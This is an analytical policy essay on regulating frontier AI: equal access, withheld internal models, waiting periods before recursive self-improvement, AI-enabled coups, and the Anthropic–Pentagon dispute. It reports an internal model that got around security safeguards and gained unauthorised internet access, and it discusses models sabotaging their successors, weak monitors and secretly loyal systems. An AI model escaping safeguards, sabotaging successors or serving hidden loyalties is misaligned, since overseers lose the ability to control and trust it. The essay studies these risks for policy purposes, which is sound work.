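These sums measure the donors' effort and access, but not whether they succeeded. The donors also disagree with one another. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry set up a body to regulate itself, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

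### Deciding case by case

Officials can favour particular companies even without a clear federal law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point to the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which the government lifted within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

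The government's August framework may leave out Meta and SpaceX. This could be favouritism, or it could reflect which models are best at hacking. Outsiders cannot tell which while the text remains unpublished.

A president's personal discretion does not necessarily entrench any one company, because the favoured company can change when the president changes his mind or after the next election. But it makes access to the president more valuable, which helps companies whose leaders can reach him directly. Congress avoided this problem in 1866 by offering every telegraph company the same terms, though Western Union remained dominant.

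Mistakes in statutes can last a long time. The government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over minimum railway rates in 1920 and did not remove most rate controls until 1980.

### Safeguards and their record

History best supports placing narrow duties on companies without controlling who can enter the market. Federal railway rules took this approach before 1920 and did not themselves keep rivals out, although the cost of building track limits what that period can show. The three state frontier AI laws take the same approach, requiring developers to disclose and report but not to get permission.

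Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety tests, transparency, competition and data protection. They doubt that an industry body could do the job alone. The model for such a body would be FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, but FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and a government agency supervises it. The campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with this government backing.

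Expert agencies have a mixed record. The Interstate Commerce Commission restrained the railways once Congress had strengthened it, but later protected them from trucks. A broad remit might make an AI agency less dependent on one industry, but the Commission protected the railways even though it also oversaw trucks and barges. The AI Now Institute adds that a new agency might have to take over work from existing ones. Its independence would also be uncertain. An essay listed by The Regulatory Review argues that the Supreme Court's recent *Slaughter* and *Cook* rulings raise new questions about how independent such agencies can be. If a president can dismiss an agency's leaders at will, creating one may not end case-by-case favours.

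Expiry dates would force legislators to reconsider rules that no longer fit. None of the main railway or telegraph laws described here had one, so there is no direct test of their effect. The long life of minimum rates suggests expiry dates would have helped, but in the 1930s the Commission used time limits to help railways restore rates they had cut to compete with ships and barges. An expiry date also gives lobbyists a fixed day to prepare for. LawAI recommends periodic reviews and a designated body to keep definitions up to date, and California already requires an annual reassessment.

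The evidence for open records is better. The western railways cancelled their unfiled rate agreement within two weeks of the Justice Department's request for a copy. Frontier safety reports are harder to publish, because they may describe dangerous flaws. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share these reports through a secure channel. That would let several states check one another's work, though the public would learn nothing from it. States could still publish who met with the regulator and what changes each company asked for.

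A private right to sue helps when an agency sides with the industry. The *Lincoln Daily Call* proved in court that Western Union's charges were unfair before any federal agency regulated telegraph rates, but the case took ten years. A startup might not survive that long, and a large company could use the same right to tie up a small competitor in court. The Illinois law creates no private right to sue.

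The historical record shows the problem of regulators moving into industry, but not whether limiting such moves works. A waiting period would have delayed Aldace Walker, who left the Interstate Commerce Commission to run a railway association. Such a rule might also discourage AI researchers from taking government jobs, because most of the other employers who want their skills are the companies they would regulate.

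## Does wider access reduce dangerous concentrations of power?

A company has market power if it can raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. It has power over public life if it can sway elections, spy on opponents or ignore the law and nobody can stop it. Market power often leads to power over public life, since monopoly profits can pay for lobbyists, but a rule may limit one without limiting the other. A telegraph company that charged every newspaper the same rate could still have leaked a political party's telegrams, as critics accused Western Union of doing in 1876.

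Equal prices also do little to limit large fortunes. A developer that makes $1,000 from each of 10 million customers earns $10 billion whether or not it treats them alike. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in January of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence they would bring (Fortune, 2026).

Equal access can limit power over public life mainly by letting a powerful group's opponents use the same tools. It would protect a newspaper, a trade union or an opposition party that a developer might otherwise cut off. But this works only for models the developer sells.

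### Models that nobody can buy

A carrier's duties apply to the services it offers to the public. A factory owner who carried only his own goods in his own wagons had no duties to other shippers. The Chicago Board of Trade could have escaped its duty under the 1889 ruling if it had stopped selling its price quotations. In the same way, a developer could escape a neutrality rule by withholding its model.

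*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the companies had struggled to control these models in tests, and that many employees no longer thought anyone could release them safely. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

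OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives an example of the danger, reporting that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

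A developer can profit from a model without selling access to it. Mills describes one option in which companies keep their strongest models internal and instead release products for business, science and mathematics. If a developer used a withheld model to design drugs and sold only the drugs, a rival drug company could not complain of unequal access, because nobody outside the developer would have access.

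Strict access rules could encourage developers to withhold models. In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposed that companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, but not those of internal models. Publishing the weights would give the model to every rival, so a developer could protect its lead by never offering the model to the public. A rule that only required equal prices for all customers would create a much weaker incentive to withhold, because the developer could still choose the price.

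### Release before research

In December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the most direct proposal for withheld models in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Under his rule, a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days.

Patel was amending a plan that Amodei (2026) had published two days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which then build even better ones. He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants a federal law to slow recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

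Here is how the two rules would apply to a model a company finished on 1 March, assuming a 90-day wait in both cases.

| Rule | Public release | Earliest use in building a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Not required | 30 May |
| Patel, immediate release | 1 March | 30 May |
| Patel, release after two months of safety work | 1 May | 30 July |
| Patel, no release | – | Never |

Patel's main argument is about safety. He reasons that if a company does not trust a model with the public, it should not trust the model to build its successor, because any hidden flaw or sabotage could pass to a more capable system.

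He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes work on filters, interfaces and legal questions, which slows research. According to a leaked investors' letter he cites, Anthropic's own share of Claude use had grown from less than 10 per cent in the first half of 2026 to about a third, and an estimated 70 per cent or more of the company's computing went on training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If these estimates are right, Anthropic already depends less on serving the public than its sales suggest.

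A perfectly obedient model might be too dangerous to sell but fairly safe to use internally, because a public model serves strangers, some of whom want to build weapons, while an internal model works mainly for the company's own staff. This weakens the safety argument. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a user making a weapon would also miss a model sabotaging its successor. That is a good point about monitoring, but it doesn't show that the two dangers are always the same.

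AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay mostly convincing but doubted that a trouble-free public release would show a model was safe for building its successor. Patel's exception allowing the public version to refuse advanced AI research adds to this doubt, because the 90 days would then not test the model on the work that worries him most.

He would also let a company use Mythos internally as long as the public could use Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards. The public would then learn roughly how capable the company's models were without gaining access to their most dangerous abilities. This would still help legislators, who can hardly respond to a model they do not know exists.

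Either waiting period would gain only a little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate assumes the rule covers every small improvement. If it covered only major new models, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps.

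Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which is shorter than the period Amodei recommended for everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, that delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

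Patel's rule resembles the commodities clause of 1906 more than a duty to serve. The clause restricted what a railway could carry for itself, and Patel would restrict what a developer could do with its own model. Patel's rule would be harder to enforce, because outsiders can see coal trains but not research inside a data centre.

### What a small group could do with a model of its own

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

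- **Replacement:** leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone trains a system to serve him while it appears to serve an army or a government.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group has far better AI than anyone else for tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Wider access addresses only one of the three dangers, exclusive access. Giving citizens a good chatbot does little to weaken a general whose drones obey only him. Wider access could make secret loyalty worse, because the army, the courts and the press might all come to rely on the same corrupted model. Independent auditors and several competing suppliers would protect these institutions better. The argument rests on scenarios, since nobody has yet staged a coup this way, but the three dangers need different rules however likely each one is.

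Equal terms of access also do not give everyone the same resources. If a developer can run a million copies of a model and a newspaper can afford only a hundred, the developer has ten thousand times as many, even if both pay the same rate.

There is still a good case for wider access. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution (2026)* warns that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work on frontier AI. It recommends a well-funded research commons instead of openness regardless of the consequences. Outside researchers with strong models of their own could check a developer's claims and build defences without its permission.

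Open weights would do the most to spread control over AI models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters like open models because no single company controls who uses them. But because nobody can take an open model away from its users, criminals would keep access along with a government's critics.

### The cryptography findings

The strongest recent argument for restriction came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

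The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Equal access would have helped attackers first, because publishing an attack makes it available to everyone at once, while replacing the cryptography takes months. If the companies had published a working attack on 5 December, a bank that finished replacing its systems at the end of June would have been exposed for nearly seven months.

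But this is a reason to restrict certain findings and abilities, not every use of a strong model. Patel's rule would allow filters for cryptographic attacks if they worked. The argument also holds only temporarily. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Two of them found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

Secrecy also concentrates power. For now, two companies and the US government know about weaknesses that outsiders cannot examine. The National Security Agency, which advises organisations on how to protect themselves, also spies on foreign communications. There is no evidence that it has exploited these weaknesses, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

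### Partial access

A developer does not have to choose between keeping a model to itself and giving it to everyone.

| Who gets access | What this could limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders | Attacks on important software | The developer chooses them |
| Independent auditors | Secret loyalties and reckless internal use | They may lack the power to stop anything |
| Congress, courts and the executive | Exclusive use by one branch | All may depend on one developer |
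| The public, with filters | Secrecy about general capabilities | The strongest abilities may stay private |

Auditors can get access to models that developers withhold from ordinary customers. Amodei wants all frontier developers to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei's proposed risk assessments would cover internal use as well as training.

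*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This is a good reason not to rely on evaluators whom a developer can dismiss. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer the objection by requiring developers to give evaluators access. It would also let the government, under a defined procedure, block internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power, though he expects the decisions to be contentious because the science of measuring risk is immature.

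Giving several branches of government access to frontier models could also help them check one another. If an intelligence agency used a model to search private records, a congressional committee or a court might need an equally capable model to review what the agency had done. The Post Roads Act of 1866 gave government telegrams priority but did not provide for one part of government to check another. An AI law meant to do so would have to give Congress and the courts accounts that the president could not switch off, preferably with more than one supplier.

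### When the government is the customer

Some critics would remove the companies' power by nationalizing them. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them (2026)* proposes turning both into federal agencies under congressional oversight. That would put their profits in public hands but also place two competing developers under one government. A president who controlled both agencies could have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, unless Congress could enforce its oversight.

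The government and Anthropic have already fought over this kind of control. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

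The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel supply chain risk designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

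A broad duty to serve would have strengthened the Pentagon's position. A carrier could refuse dangerous or unlawful traffic, but not a customer whose lawful plans it disliked. If the law had treated the Pentagon as an ordinary customer, Anthropic would have had to supply Claude for any lawful surveillance. This would have removed one obstacle to such surveillance and left the public to rely on Congress and the courts to limit it.

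Anthropic's refusal was an exercise of private power too. Nobody elected its executives to decide how the armed forces should work, and a different company might refuse for worse reasons. But Congress can pass surveillance and weapons laws that bind every agency, whichever model it buys. Until Congress does, forcing a developer to serve the government removes a check on government power without replacing it.

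The same duty could protect citizens from the government. If officials pressed a developer to cut off a newspaper that had criticised them, the newspaper could ask a court to restore its access. A sensible law would therefore require developers to serve private customers but let them refuse government work. A rule that only banned discrimination would be less of a problem, since a developer's ban on mass surveillance could apply equally to every customer.

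### When does access become a right?

Reslan, Malfacini and Chen argue in *Access to Generative AI* (2026) that access to a new technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people without it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. They ask whether generative AI is following this path. Their test is based on what people lose by going without access, so it applies whether or not the seller is a monopoly.

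A right to AI access would go further than a duty to serve, which helps only people who can pay. Kevin Frazier, who wants Congress to guarantee popular access to AI, points out that rural Americans waited decades for electricity. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access. Chris Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, cites the inequalities left by earlier technologies, including railways. Lehane was OpenAI's head of policy, and the company would gain if governments paid for everyone to use its products.

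Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) add in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that the public has a claim on AI because developers trained it largely on knowledge the public produced. They note that the European Union's AI Act guarantees no right of access. They also accept that energy and computing power are limited, so a workable right would have to specify how much each person could use.

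The participation test probably does not require access to the strongest model. Someone who needs AI to apply for a job or deal with a public office may manage well with a cheap, older one. Access to such a model would narrow the gap between citizens who can pay for AI and those who cannot, but it would do little to help either group check the power of a company or agency with a far stronger model.
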